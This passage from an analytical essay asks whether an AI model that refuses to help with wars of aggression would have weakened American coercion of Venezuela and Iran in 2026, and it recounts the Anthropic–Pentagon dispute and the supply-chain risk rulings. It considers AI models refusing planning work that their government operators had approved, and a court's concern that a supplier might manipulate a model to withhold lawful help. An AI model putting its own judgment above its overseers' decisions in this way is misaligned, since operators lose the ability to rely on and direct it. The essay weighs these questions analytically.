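| Blockade of Iran's ports | Refuse | Probably refuse | Crews could do it |

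The raid on Caracas is the hardest case for the narrow constraint. Few acts violate another state's independence more plainly than carrying off its president, though a lawyer could argue that the raid lacked the scale of a manifest violation because it was over within hours. The attacks on the boats differed from the raid because they were not attacks on another state's territory or forces.

These judgements assume that the AI had accurate information about how it was being used. A planning system given only an indictment and a request to protect police officers during an arrest might have helped plan the raid under either constraint. A system helping to choose hundreds of targets across Iran would be very unlikely to mistake the operation for police work, though it might still have accepted the claim of self-defence.

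In Venezuela, refusal would probably have changed very little. More than 150 aircraft took part in the raid, and the troops who seized Maduro were human. The United States had done something similar before language models existed, when it invaded Panama in December 1989 and two weeks later took the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, prisoner to face drug charges. Refusal would not have made the threat noticeably less believable to Maduro either. He could see an aircraft carrier off his coast, and the reports about Claude appeared only after he was in jail. He seems to have doubted that Trump would attack, for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon's software.

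The bombing of Iran in June 2025 needed long-range crewed bombers and very heavy bombs, and the United States had prepared for such a strike for years. An AI that refused to help might have slowed the planners somewhat.

The war of 2026 is the one case in which refusal might have mattered militarily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff can prepare 200 targets a day with AI and 50 without it. A list of 2,000 targets then takes 10 days with AI and 40 without. The difference hardly matters for power stations and nuclear plants, because they don't move and planners can prepare the list in peacetime. It matters for mobile missile launchers, which planners have to find again every few hours. If the Americans had found fewer launchers, more Iranian missiles would have hit Gulf cities and American bases.

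Refusal would therefore have weakened a threat to disarm Iran quickly more than a threat to wreck its power supply. Trump made the second kind of threat over the strait, and crewed aircraft and cruise missiles could have carried it out. Crewed bombers had hit Iran's nuclear sites eight months before the war, so its leaders had no reason to think Washington needed a language model to attack them again.

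Iran was attacked twice while talks were under way, so its leaders may have fully believed the American threats and still expected that complying would not keep them safe. Doubt that the United States would use force therefore also does not explain well why Iran held out.

People who value compellence can point to some results. Rodríguez complied after the raid, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in April and a preliminary deal in June. An AI that refused aggression would have opposed the attacks that preceded these results. But the United States still had enough crewed forces to carry out the attacks, so in 2026 the constraint would have made these threats harder to carry out, but not impossible. That could change if the Pentagon replaces many of its crews and planning staff with AI over the next ten years.

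A constrained AI might also have caused problems in defence. It could plainly have helped to stop Iran's attacks on Gulf states that had not joined the war. Iranian missiles aimed at American bases are a harder case, because a state that starts an unlawful war cannot claim self-defence against a lawful response. An AI that applied this rule strictly would let the missiles hit its own side's soldiers. No government would buy such a system, so designers would have to let the AI intercept incoming weapons whoever had started the war. The same exception would let it protect tankers in the strait while still refusing to help turn back ships bound for Iran.

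### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control, but it did not rule out aggression. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the company's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. The terms would not have barred Claude from helping to plan the raid on Caracas or the attack on Iran, as long as people chose and approved the targets.

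Unlike an anti-aggression constraint, the two limits were only clauses in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it objected to a private company having any say.

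Under "all lawful uses", the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and they approved both attacks. An AI that refuses aggression could therefore conflict with those terms in practice, even though aggression is unlawful. An anti-aggression constraint would require the government to let the model make part of that decision, a larger concession than Anthropic had asked for.

On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The attack on Iran began the next day.

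Hegseth then made the designation under two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the government had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

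The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court also relied on occasions when Claude had declined government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

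The ruling matters for any company that might choose to build an anti-aggression constraint. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because the supplier might train a model to withhold lawful help, it could also exclude one that openly trained its model to refuse some wars. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the argument for allowing this, which is that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether an essential tool will work. The worry is reasonable if a company could change its terms during a war. It is weaker if a legislature has adopted the rule and the armed forces have tested it, because commanders would then know in advance what the AI would refuse.

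### How easily another supplier can step in

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic, with some justification, that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its model in classified systems, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Trump's order, although it said its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most models would probably not have refused on their own either. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that leading models seldom declined targeting tasks.

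Moving the work to another model took longer than signing contracts. Salvaggio relays a report that officers were asking Claude about targets in Iran hours after Trump banned it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the government kept using its special version of Claude after the designation. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the ban because it did not want judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. By 20 November, the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

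The replacement seems to have taken between a few weeks and nine months. How much a refusal matters therefore depends on when it comes. If a supplier announces its limits while negotiating a contract, the customer has time to go elsewhere. If a model already built into the planning system refuses on the first morning of a war, the staff have to work without it for at least the opening phase, which may be the phase a threat depends on. A government that knew of this danger would keep a second model ready, and the Pentagon now has several.

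Competition between suppliers makes a lasting gap unlikely. Suppose five companies can each do the work, and each has an even chance of insisting on an anti-aggression constraint. If they decide separately, the chance that all five insist is about 3 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because each company that refuses makes the contract more valuable to the others. A government can also take a model with public weights and train the refusals out of it.

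One company's refusal would therefore harm that company greatly but do little to reduce the government's leverage. Refusal would reduce American compellence only if every capable supplier refused together, or if Congress required any AI the military bought to refuse aggression. The Pentagon could not avoid such a law by changing suppliers, but Congress could repeal it, and the target of a threat would have to judge whether repeal was likely before the deadline.
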